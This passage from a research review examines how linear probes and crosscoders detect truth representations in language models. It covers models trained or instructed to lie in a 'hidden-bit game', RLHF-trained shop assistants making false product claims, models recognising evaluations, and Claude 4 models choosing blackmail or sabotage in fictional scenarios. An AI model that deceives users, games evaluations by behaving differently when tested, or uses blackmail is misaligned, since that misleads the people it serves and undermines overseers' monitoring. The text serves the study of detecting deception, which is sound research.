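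All of this evidence comes from small models. The patching experiments on negated statements covered four models, with 100 pairs each, and those on authorship covered only two models. The factual statements are short and unambiguous, so the results may not extend to contested claims or to lies. Many probes also reached the highest measurable score. At the tokens of the text, they did so in 89% of Laubrock's comparisons for the textbook summaries and 67% for the newspaper passages, so mainly the chats could show whether transfer had got worse. Laubrock cannot share the texts in the three authorship sets because of copyright, confidentiality and missing consent, so others can fully repeat only the work on negated statements.

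### Comparing learned features

A probe can only detect a change in a property that the researcher has thought to label. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a method without this restriction, and called their first results very preliminary. A crosscoder learns a dictionary of features from the activations of two models on the same texts. It approximates each model's activation as a sum over the features:

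base activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + constant

chat activation ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat) + constant

The number fⱼ measures how active feature j is on the text. Both models share fⱼ, but each has its own direction dⱼ for the feature. Training keeps most of the fⱼ at zero for any given token. If a feature's direction in the base model shrinks to zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

Many apparently chat-only features turned out to be artefacts. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original training penalty can shrink a feature's base-model direction to zero even when the base model has that feature. The crosscoder may also represent the same concept with different features in the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, the original method produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, most of which were not specific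 to the chat model. A version that keeps only the strongest features, without penalising the length of their directions, largely avoided the problem.

One of the remaining features is active when the user states something false, and several respond to different reasons for refusing. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. This agrees with Laubrock's finding that much of the change is at the tokens after the text, even though Laubrock's main prompts had no chat template. The results also suggest how a truth direction could stay stable while behaviour changes, if post-training adds features for reacting to falsehoods that the model could already recognise. But Minder and colleagues point out that their method can't tell a new feature from an old one that has become active in different situations.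 They studied only the middle layers of small models, and their dictionaries missed much of the difference in behaviour.

Features exclusive to one model can also be hard to interpret. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that these features tend to be active on many inputs and to mix several meanings. Two newer designs reserve part of the dictionary for differences between the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that separate sets of features for each model isolate such differences better, even between models with different architectures. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested its design on ten models fine-tuned to have a narrow behaviour. It found a feature that could steer the behaviour in all ten, while the best earlier crosscoder did so for six.

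## The hidden-bit game: when a truth probe measures something else

Several of the probes described so far ranked false statements above true ones. Jayabahu shows that the choice of training examples can produce this result even when the truth remains easy to decode. This result is therefore not enough to conclude that a model trained to deceive has hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The demonstration uses a game in which the truth, the answer the model should give and the letter it should write can vary separately.

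### A matched pair of trials

In each trial, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, asks for the value, and gives a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite, using a single letter. The code changes on every trial, so no letter consistently stands for one value. Here are the labels for two trials that differ only in the word "ally" or "rival":

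| Label | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (the secret bit) | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | K | L |

The prescribed answer is what the rules of the game require, whether or not the model gives it.

Jayabahu trained some models with reinforcement learning that rewarded true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Other models only received a system prompt telling them to deceive rivals. The probes are logistic regressions on the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. Each model played 1,000 trials, of which 700 were available for training the probes. The ally-fitted probe used only the roughly 350 ally trials among these, while the mixed probe used all 700. The probes were tested on recovering the secret bit in about 150 new rival trials.

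### Why the two AUROCs sum to one

On ally trials, the truth and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe for either is the same calculation and yields the same weights. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier shown that losses without labels leave a probe's target ambiguous, but here it is ambiguous even though every label is correct.

On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite. Suppose the ally-fitted probe gives four rival trials these scores:

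| Rival trial | Truth | Prescribed answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −1 |

If the probe is meant to detect truth, A and B should score higher than C and D. Of the four possible pairs, only B and D are in the right order, so the AUROC is 1/4. If the probe is meant to detect the prescribed answer, C and D should score higher. The other three pairs are then in the right order, and the AUROC is 3/4. Every pair counts towards exactly one of the two figures, and a tie counts half towards each, so

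AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

A truth probe with an AUROC of 0.006 is therefore also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.994. This follows from the labels alone, so confirming it in an experiment only checks the code. The labels don't determine which answer a probe fitted on ally trials will track on rival trials, because that depends on the activations.

Probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones for a similar reason. Jayabahu compares the user's role to negation and the prescribed answer to the polarity-sensitive direction of Bürger and colleagues. Both problems have a similar remedy, which is to train the probe on both kinds of example.

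### Recovering the bit

The table gives results at the last layer, where the activation feeds directly into the output.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Ally-fitted probe | Mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, reward-trained with other rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
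| Gemma 2 9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward-trained | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, reward-trained | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The first row is the average of three training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.005 for the ally-fitted probe. The mixed probe scored perfectly in all three runs, so the secret bit was still linearly decodable in a model that always lied to rivals.

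The ally-fitted probe also ranked rival trials perfectly in earlier layers. In one Gemma run, its AUROC fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and to zero from layer 29 of 42. Mallen and colleagues had seen a milder drop in the later layers of their quirky models.

The comparison between the two probes is not entirely fair, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not repeat the test with equal numbers. Additional ally trials would not have separated the two labels, so the size of the training set is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the experiment does not measure how much of the gain came from the rival trials. A monitor may not have such trials, because they are labelled examples of the model lying.

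Reversing the sign of the ally-fitted probe would also give a nearly perfect score on rival trials, but it would reverse the ranking of the ally trials as well. The mixed probe is not simply this reversed probe, which would have a cosine similarity of −1 with the original. In four reward-trained models, the similarity at the last layer was between 0.53 and 0.59. Nor could a linear probe work out the truth from the role and the prescribed answer alone. It would have to count the prescribed answer positively for allies and negatively for rivals, which a weighted sum cannot do. (Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's scores on new ally trials, so its performance on both roles remains unconfirmed.)

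### Models whose probes did not invert

The last two models in the table answered falsely about half of the time because each always reported the same value, whatever the true bit was. Jayabahu found this by separating the trials by the true bit. Without that separation, the rate might suggest that the models had partly learned to lie. The Llama model told every rival that the value was 1, so it was truthful when the bit was 1 and false when it was 0. The Mistral model always said 0. Checking whether a model always writes the same letter would miss this, because the changing code turns a constant value into a mixture of letters.

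This probably explains why their ally-fitted probes did not invert. An answer that is the same for every rival contains no information about the bit, so the activations held no reversed answer for the probe to follow. A probe that tracked the prescribed answer would still have scored near zero, since the rules had not changed. The scores of 0.815 and 0.969 therefore suggest that the inverted probes in other models followed the answer the model was about to give, not the answer the game required. Jayabahu did not test this directly, which would require comparing the probe with both labels on trials where the model breaks the rules.

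The rewards may have contributed to these failures to learn the game. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a model that lied to everyone earned 0.25 points per trial on average, while one that played correctly earned 1.25. After Jayabahu changed the rewards so that a model lost 0.5 points for lying to everyone, Qwen 2.5 14B learned to treat allies and rivals differently.

A reward-trained model and an instructed one can also look different inside because they behave differently. In a version of the game where Llama 3.1 8B answered with the digit itself, the probe fitted on ally trials scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model but at least 0.985 on the instructed one. The instructed model lied to rivals in only 73.5% of trials and answered allies correctly in only 90.2%, so the gap may reflect its weaker play rather than training hiding the truth in a way that an instruction does not. In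 eight comparisons using Gemma and Qwen models, where both versions played perfectly, the probe scored 0.000 on both.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A refitted probe is trained anew for each condition, whereas a frozen probe is trained once and applied unchanged. Jayabahu compared the two on instructed Llama 3.1 8B, using 15 system prompts ranging from a hint that revealing the value might be unwise to a demand to lie to every rival without exception. The model's weights stayed the same, and it again answered with a digit.

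The frozen probe was fitted to the ally trials of one prompt. On the rival trials of the other 14, its AUROC ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Probes refitted to each prompt's own ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000. For one prompt, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986 on the same rival trials, although both had classified new ally trials perfectly.

Suppose, for example, that the first entry of an activation is 1 when the true bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0, and that the second entry encodes the answer the model is about to give in the same way. When the bit is 1, an ally trial has the activation (1, 1) and a rival trial has (1, −1). When the bit is 0, all signs are reversed.

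| Probe weights | Ally trial, bit 1 | Rival trial, bit 1 | AUROC on rival trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | −1 | 0 |

Both probes give identical scores on ally trials, so no test on those trials could show a difference between them. But a modest change in the relative weights reverses the result on rival trials. If the training data included both kinds of trial, the second entry would no longer correlate with the truth, and the probe would learn to give it no weight.

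A stronger instruction is unlikely to have reversed the model's representation of truth, although the refitted scores alone could suggest that it had. The frozen scores show that one direction continued to work for every prompt. Changing the prompt did affect the activations, though, and from layer 16 onwards it moved them further on rival trials than on ally trials. A difference between refitted scores can therefore come from the model, the probe or both. In the experiments of Natarajan and colleagues, it came from the probe, because the test replies stayed the same.

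### When the model has to infer the bit

The experiment's main weakness is that the prompt states the secret bit. A probe that recovers the bit may be detecting a copy that attention has carried from the prompt to the last token. This would still show that the information is available at that token, but it would be little evidence of how a model represents a fact it has to work out or remember.

Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model has to infer the bit. In one prompt, queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q, so the bit is 0. Other prompts use "more than" or swap the numbers, so neither the order of the numbers nor the wording of the rule determines the answer on its own.

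In instructed Gemma 2 9B, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. When the prompt stated the bit, the mixed probe reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay is good evidence that the probe was not reading a copied token. A mixed probe trained on two kinds of question also transferred to two others, with AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 on.

However, no tested model lied reliably in this version. Gemma gave false answers in 54.5% of rival trials and correct answers in 73.3% of ally trials. The figures for Qwen 2.5 14B were 63.9% and 86.3%. Three attempts to train a model with rewards also failed. The probes fitted on ally trials fell below chance, to 0.374 in Gemma and 0.285 in Qwen, but constant lying and a nearly perfect inversion have appeared together only when the prompt states the bit.

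This version also shows that a frozen probe can mislead. A mixed probe from the reward-trained Gemma model, trained on stated bits, scored as low as 0.282 on inferred bits. Refitted probes reached 1.000, so the information was present, but along a direction that the frozen probe did not use.

Steering gave little sign that the models use the mixed direction. In instructed Gemma, with the bit stated in the prompt as 1, the share of truthful answers to rivals ranged only from 37% to 52% when different amounts of this direction were added at layer 32. With the ally-fitted direction, it ranged from 16% to 93%. The mixed direction therefore recovered the truth better but affected the answer less, as with several of the directions discussed earlier. Even the larger effect does not show that the model uses the truth, because steering the same way on every trial may simply favour the answer "1".

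### Flips under instructed lying

Aliasing can also be partial. Many deception probes learn to detect which instruction a prompt contains, while their users want to know whether the model is lying. If honest and dishonest instructions are equally common, the two labels agree in this share of cases:

agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate when told to be honest) + lying rate when told to be dishonest]

On rival trials with five pairs of instructions, Gemma lied 12.1% of the time under honest instructions and 85.0% under dishonest ones, so the labels for instruction and lying agreed 86% of the time. Jayabahu then tested whether such probes could separate lies from truthful answers when every prompt had a dishonest instruction. At the last layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one new wording and 0.080 for another, so the probes did not consistently track lying.

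In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) found an early case of inversion. They asked Llama 2 70B chat whether simple statements were true, with system prompts that told it to be honest or to lie. They trained truth probes on individual attention heads under one prompt and tested them under the other. In the early and middle layers, some probes transferred with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many fell to as little as 10%, and the weights of the honest and lying probes pointed in opposite directions.

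The successful transfer suggests that the probe detected more than the coming answer, because a probe that detected only the answer would have been wrong under the other prompt. The later inversion is ambiguous because the truth and the answer coincide under the honest prompt. Campbell and colleagues say the reversed signal could represent truth, intent or the answer tokens. They also copied the activations of 46 attention heads from the honest run into the lying run, which raised accuracy on scientific facts from 4% to 83%. These heads affect the answer, but the copied activations may contain the instruction and the planned answer as well as the truth.

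In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), Long, Fu and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with a truthful, a neutral and a deceptive prompt. They trained separate probes for each prompt to predict the answer the model was supposed to give. The probes worked under all three prompts, and Long and colleagues conclude that the models preserve the facts and change the answer at a late stage.

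Their probes can rule out that a deceptive prompt removes all linearly decodable information related to truth, but they can't determine whether that information is the truth or the planned answer. Under the deceptive prompt, the required answer is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives a probe for the other. Under the other two prompts, the labels are identical. Training a single truth probe on the truthful and deceptive prompts together would have separated the truth from the required answer. The models also failed to follow the deceptive instruction fairly often. Llama, for example, still judged 32% of negated statements correctly under the deceptive prompt. Those cases could have shown whether a probe tracked the required answer or the one the model gave.

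Long and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into a small number of active features, much as a crosscoder does for two models. The average features under the deceptive prompt differed sharply from those under the truthful prompt, especially in layers 10 to 16 of Llama, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed close. But the different wording of the deceptive prompt could also cause such a shift. The averages could also miss a reversal of truth, because a feature that was active for true statements under one prompt and for false statements under the other would have the same average under both prompts if the dataset were balanced.

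### How far mixed training helps

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, used a form of mixed training on Gemma 3 27B. They first trained a probe on correct and incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. The probe's classifications inverted when they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. They then added questions with the opposite-day prompt to the training data, so that the probe had to identify correct answers with or without that prompt.

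The new probe still worked on general science questions during long conversations, but it inverted on questions about the topic of the conversation. In one conversation, the assistant makes claims about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe tended to rate false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's own accuracy on these questions had fallen from 78% to zero. The researchers replayed a script written in advance, so the conversation did not need to come from Gemma.

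Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations adapt to the role the model is playing, and do not treat the change as a loss of knowledge. When the model argued both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's ranking switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories had much less effect. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts had separated correct answers from answers that follow an instruction to reverse them, but not from what a character in a conversation would say. Mixed training can rule out an alternative only if it disagrees with the truth somewhere in the training data.

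## How to test a claim that alignment training changed a model inside

Training a language model on human approval may lead it to make more false claims, either because it has lost track of the facts or because it still represents them but no longer reports them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Bullshit* that such training leaves the model's knowledge largely intact but makes the model less committed to reporting it. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. Their claim is partly about what happens inside a model, so probes can help test it.

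### How Liang and colleagues measured belief

In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues had the model play a shop assistant. A customer can see the prices of three products and asks for a feature, such as a HEPA filter in a vacuum cleaner. The assistant's prompt lists the features of all three. The researchers wrote three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, in which the cheapest product has the feature, lacks it, or has no entry for it. They compared Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant said about the feature. The table gives the share of replies in which Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

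| Product list | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No entry | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To measure belief, they asked the model whether the product had the feature, with "1" for yes and "2" for no, and used the probabilities it gave to the first token of its answer. They then computed

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between this probability and the claim, coded as 1 or 0. The index is 0 if the claims follow the belief perfectly and 1 if they are unrelated to it. (Consistent lying also gives 0.) After RLHF, the index was higher by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355.

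This measure of belief depends on the model's answer to a question. RLHF that teaches a model to say yes about products might also change its answer to the belief question, even if the model still represents the product in the same way. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. The belief question also has no option for a missing entry, so a third of the scenarios have no correct answer.

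The index can also rise when a model's claims still depend on its beliefs as strictly as before. Suppose a model has the following beliefs about four products and answers yes whenever its belief exceeds a threshold.

| Belief that the product has the feature | Claim, threshold 0.5 | Claim, threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | No | No |
| 0.3 | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes |

Lowering the threshold raises the index from 0.05 to 0.27, although the model never outputs "yes" for a less likely product and "no" for a more likely one.

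The published percentages give a rough estimate of how much this matters. For yes-or-no claims, the sensitivity measure d′ is z(share of "yes" when the product has the feature) − z(share of "yes" when it lacks it). In Llama 3 8B, d′ fell from 2.34 to 1.55. If it had stayed at 2.34, a model that said yes for 97.8% of products with the feature would have falsely said yes for roughly 37% of those without it. The actual figure was 67.9%. So the model became much readier to say yes, and its claims distinguished less well between products with and without the feature, though they were still clearly related to the truth.

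A probe would add a measure that does not depend on the assistant's answer. It could use the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the assistant replies, to predict whether the product has the feature. As in the hidden-bit game, a harder version would make the model infer this. For example, the prompt could list "runs only on mains power" when the customer wants a cordless model.

### Four hypotheses and their predictions

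Suppose RLHF has made a model's claims about products less accurate. The information may have been lost, so that the activations no longer distinguish products with a given feature from those without it. It may still be present but lie along a different direction. The representation may also be unchanged but lead to a different answer. Finally, the model may represent itself as being in another role or situation, such as playing a pushy salesperson in a story, and produce the answer that character would give.

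The table shows what each hypothesis predicts after RLHF. For the last column, researchers patch the trained model's activations for the product list into the checkpoint from just before RLHF.

| Hypothesis | Refitted probe | Frozen base-model probe | Model's answers | Earlier checkpoint with exchanged activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | Falls towards 0.5 | Falls | Wrong in every role | Becomes less accurate |
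| Rearranged | Stays high | Falls | Right or wrong | Becomes less accurate |
| Read out differently | Stays high | Stays high | Wrong in every role | Stays accurate |
| Another role | Stays high | Stays high | Wrong as a seller, right in other roles | Stays accurate |

Loss and rearrangement predict the same result for the frozen probe and the exchange, so only the refitted probe clearly separates them. A changed readout and a changed role predict the same results for everything except the model's answers. Even the answers may not separate them clearly, because RLHF on sales conversations might teach a readout that applies only when the model is selling something. Rearrangement alone does not predict false claims, since the later layers may have adapted to it. More than one of these hypotheses can be true at once.

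Inserting activations from a later checkpoint into an earlier one is more informative when the earlier checkpoint stays accurate than when it fails. Du and colleagues found that activations from post-trained models often failed when inserted into base models, even though the truth direction had hardly changed. A failure may therefore come from some other incompatibility between the checkpoints.

Loss of information is the hardest of the four to establish, because a linear probe can miss information that is still there, and an AUROC far below 0.5 would suggest a reversed ranking instead. Jayabahu cites a study in which reinforcement learning lowered probes' AUROC on unfamiliar domains to a mean of 0.376 across four models, with widely varying scores, although the training never targeted the probes.

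### The procedure

1. Write down the claim, the layer and token to probe, and the smallest change that will count, before seeing any results.
2. Test a checkpoint from every stage of training, starting with the base model.
3. Use data on which truth and its rivals have different labels.
4. Compare the probes with a text-only classifier and with probes fitted to shuffled labels, and compare the trained model with a control model that had the same amount of further training without the alignment data.
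5. Repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. Exchange activations between checkpoints and steer along the probe's direction, to see whether the differences found so far affect the answers.

The threshold in step 1 matters because "the model still knows" is a claim that something did not change. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) studied an OLMo 3 model trained by reinforcement learning to write code. Over 2,400 training steps, the model's recall of information from the prompt fell from 0.590 to 0.510, while a refitted probe showed no trend. The paper warns that this does not prove the information stayed constant, since a small or noisy experiment can miss a real decline. A better rule is to choose a margin, say 0.05 AUROC, and conclude that the information survived only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin.

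The same paper shows why intermediate checkpoints are useful. OLMo 2 7B failed to recall the required information in 194 of 400 cases as a base model and in 58 after supervised fine-tuning. The two later stages lowered this only to 49 and then 48. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Someone who compared only the base and final models could have credited preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with a change that happened before either began.

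For step 3, the shop scenarios need a change. Their customers always want the feature, so a product that has it is always good news for the customer. A probe could learn to detect good news instead of the feature, much as CCS found pleasant and unpleasant sentences in COPA. If half of the customers want to avoid the feature, the labels come apart. Take the question of whether a vacuum cleaner uses bags:

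| Vacuum cleaner | Customer wants | True answer | Pleasing answer | Good news? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bags | Bags | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bagless | Bags | No | Yes | No |
| Uses bags | No bags | Yes | No | No |
| Bagless | No bags | No | No | Yes |

If each case appears equally often, any two of the last three columns agree exactly half the time. A probe that tracked the pleasing answer or the good news would therefore predict the truth no better than chance.

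Step 4 needs the control model because any further training moves the activations somewhat, and that alone may make a frozen probe perform worse. Laubrock used this kind of control for supervised fine-tuning. For RLHF, the control could be trained on the same shop conversations with a reward for brief replies instead of customer satisfaction.

The seeds in step 5 have to vary the training itself, because a second training run might produce a different model. Fitting a probe ten times to one trained model shows only how stable the probe is.

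### A run with invented numbers

The results in this example are invented. Researchers train five models for customer satisfaction and five control models, and set a margin of 0.05 AUROC in advance. They count false claims, meaning pleasing answers that are wrong, when the model plays a shop assistant talking to a customer and when it plays a product tester writing an internal report.

| Measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF | Control |
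|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe, AUROC | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Frozen base-model probe, AUROC | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| False claims as shop assistant | – | 12% | 68% | 14% |
| False claims as product tester | – | 10% | 30% | 11% |

A text-only classifier scores 0.58, and probes fitted to shuffled labels score 0.50. The difference between the RLHF and control models is −0.01 for the refitted probe (confidence interval −0.02 to 0.00) and −0.02 for the frozen probe (−0.04 to 0.00). Both intervals lie within the margin.

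The probe results are evidence against both loss and rearrangement, at least at the layer and token tested. Loss would be the better explanation if the refitted probe's score had fallen to 0.70 while the control's stayed at 0.96, and rearrangement would be if only the frozen probe's score had fallen.

The answers suggest that a change of role explains some, but not all, of the increase in false claims. False claims rose by 56 points when the model was a shop assistant and by 20 points when it was a product tester, so about a third of the increase remains when the model is no longer selling. A general change in readout could explain that third. The rest could come from a changed role or from a readout specific to selling.

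The researchers then patch activations from the RLHF model into the checkpoint from before RLHF. As a shop assistant, that checkpoint had a false-claim rate of 12%. Patching the product list raises the rate only to 15%, which agrees with the probes. Patching the sentence that assigns the role, which comes before the product list, raises it to 40%. How the model represents its role therefore accounts for half of the increase after RLHF, which we would not expect if training had changed only the final readout.

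This hypothetical result would support the part of the claim about knowledge, but only in the sense that the model still represents the product's features when it answers. The other part, that the model "cares less about truth", would be too broad, because the model would mostly have become more willing to please customers when it is selling. To show that the model still uses the information about features at all, the researchers would have to steer along the probe's direction and check whether what the model says about the product changes.

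### Models that recognise a test

A model might answer differently because it classifies the shop scenario as a test. If RLHF or an earlier training stage makes it better at recognising tests, it could make fewer false claims in the experiment without making fewer to real customers. This is a special case of the role hypothesis, and the truth probes would not detect it because the product information stays intact.

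*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* measured how well OLMo 3 models recognize evaluations at each stage of training. The researchers built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation. They then tested whether this direction separated real chat messages from questions in MASK, the honesty benchmark. It did so to some extent in the base models and better after supervised fine-tuning, with little change at later stages. All six models in the study reached an AUROC above 0.7 at their best layer.

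The models rarely mentioned being tested. In OLMo 3 32B, the share of replies with any sign of this rose from 0.9% in the base model to 6.1% in the final one. The probe's score barely predicted which prompts would produce such a remark, and in most models the correlation was no stronger than for random directions. Searching the replies for suspicion would therefore not be enough to rule out this confound. The probe is also an imperfect measure, as the paper acknowledges, because benchmark questions and chat messages differ in topic, style and length.

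For the shop experiment, researchers could apply such a probe at every checkpoint and compare false claims among prompts with similar scores. They could also rewrite the scenarios to resemble real customer messages and see whether the effect of RLHF persists.

If developers use a probe's score to train or select a model, the probe can stop measuring what it measured before, so the test should rely on probes that played no part in training.

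### How far alignment training generalises

A change that appears only in scenarios like the training data is weak evidence that training altered anything general. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage when a fictional scenario gave them a goal and an unethical way to reach it. The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, but its rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on replies that also reasoned about ethics lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of these replies, with 85 million tokens, lowered it to about 1%.

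However, training on scenarios that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit. Another dataset, with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, improved the test scores as much as the 85 million tokens did. The model trained on it also did best in the audit's overall category for misbehaviour. For the shop experiment, this suggests also testing the trained model on quite different tasks, such as advice about medicines or investments.

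Kutasov and colleagues also report evidence for the role hypothesis. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. They think the model partly treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. Training on new fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehaviour, as this explanation predicts. Even Claude Opus 4.5 answered "what do you think" differently from "what does Claude think". But these results are all about behaviour and don't show whether the model represents its role differently under another name, which a probe could test.

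Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic about alignment training in general, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues found large differences between training methods. Lindsey also notes that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes methods that inspect activations more urgent.

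### Checking a probe with descriptions in words

Some newer tools describe an activation in words without a preset concept to look for, so they could reveal that a probe has picked up something other than what it was meant to detect. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. The first receives an activation h and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation as ĥ. Training reduces the squared distance between h and ĥ, so a description scores well if it contains enough information to recover the activation.

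This objective does not require the description to be readable or correct. The researchers encourage readability by first training both copies on summaries of text, and by penalising the describing model for changing too much during later training. The finished systems recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model suspected it was being tested in cases where its output did not mention this. Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but the descriptions mentioned tests more often for evaluation transcripts than for real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic.

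The main weakness is confabulation, meaning that the descriptions sometimes contain plainly false details, such as a king who does not appear in the text, though they usually get the general theme right. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Because the descriptions can be wrong, the researchers checked their main findings by other means. In one experiment, when Claude was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Claude with the difference. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

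In the shop experiment, the most useful cases would be those where the assistant claims that the product has the feature but the probe indicates that it does not. Someone who does not know the probe's score could read the descriptions at the same token and note whether they mention a missing feature, a sales role or a test. If they mention a missing feature more often than descriptions for products that do have it, that would support the probe. Mentions of an eager salesperson or a suspected test would favour the role hypothesis.

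If the descriptions never mentioned the feature, that would be weaker evidence. A truth direction may account for very little of the variance, so it could be in the 20% to 40% that the descriptions miss. Descriptions also have the same problem as frozen and refitted probes. A describing model trained on one checkpoint may describe the next inaccurately, but if a new one is trained for each checkpoint, the descriptions could differ because the describing model has changed.

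The Jacobian lens is a simpler tool that uses a single linear map at each layer to list words for the concepts a model represents there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. Because the lens produces single words, it leaves less room for invented details than a paragraph does. But if "filter" appeared in the list, it could show only that the model is considering the filter, not whether the model represents it as present or missing.
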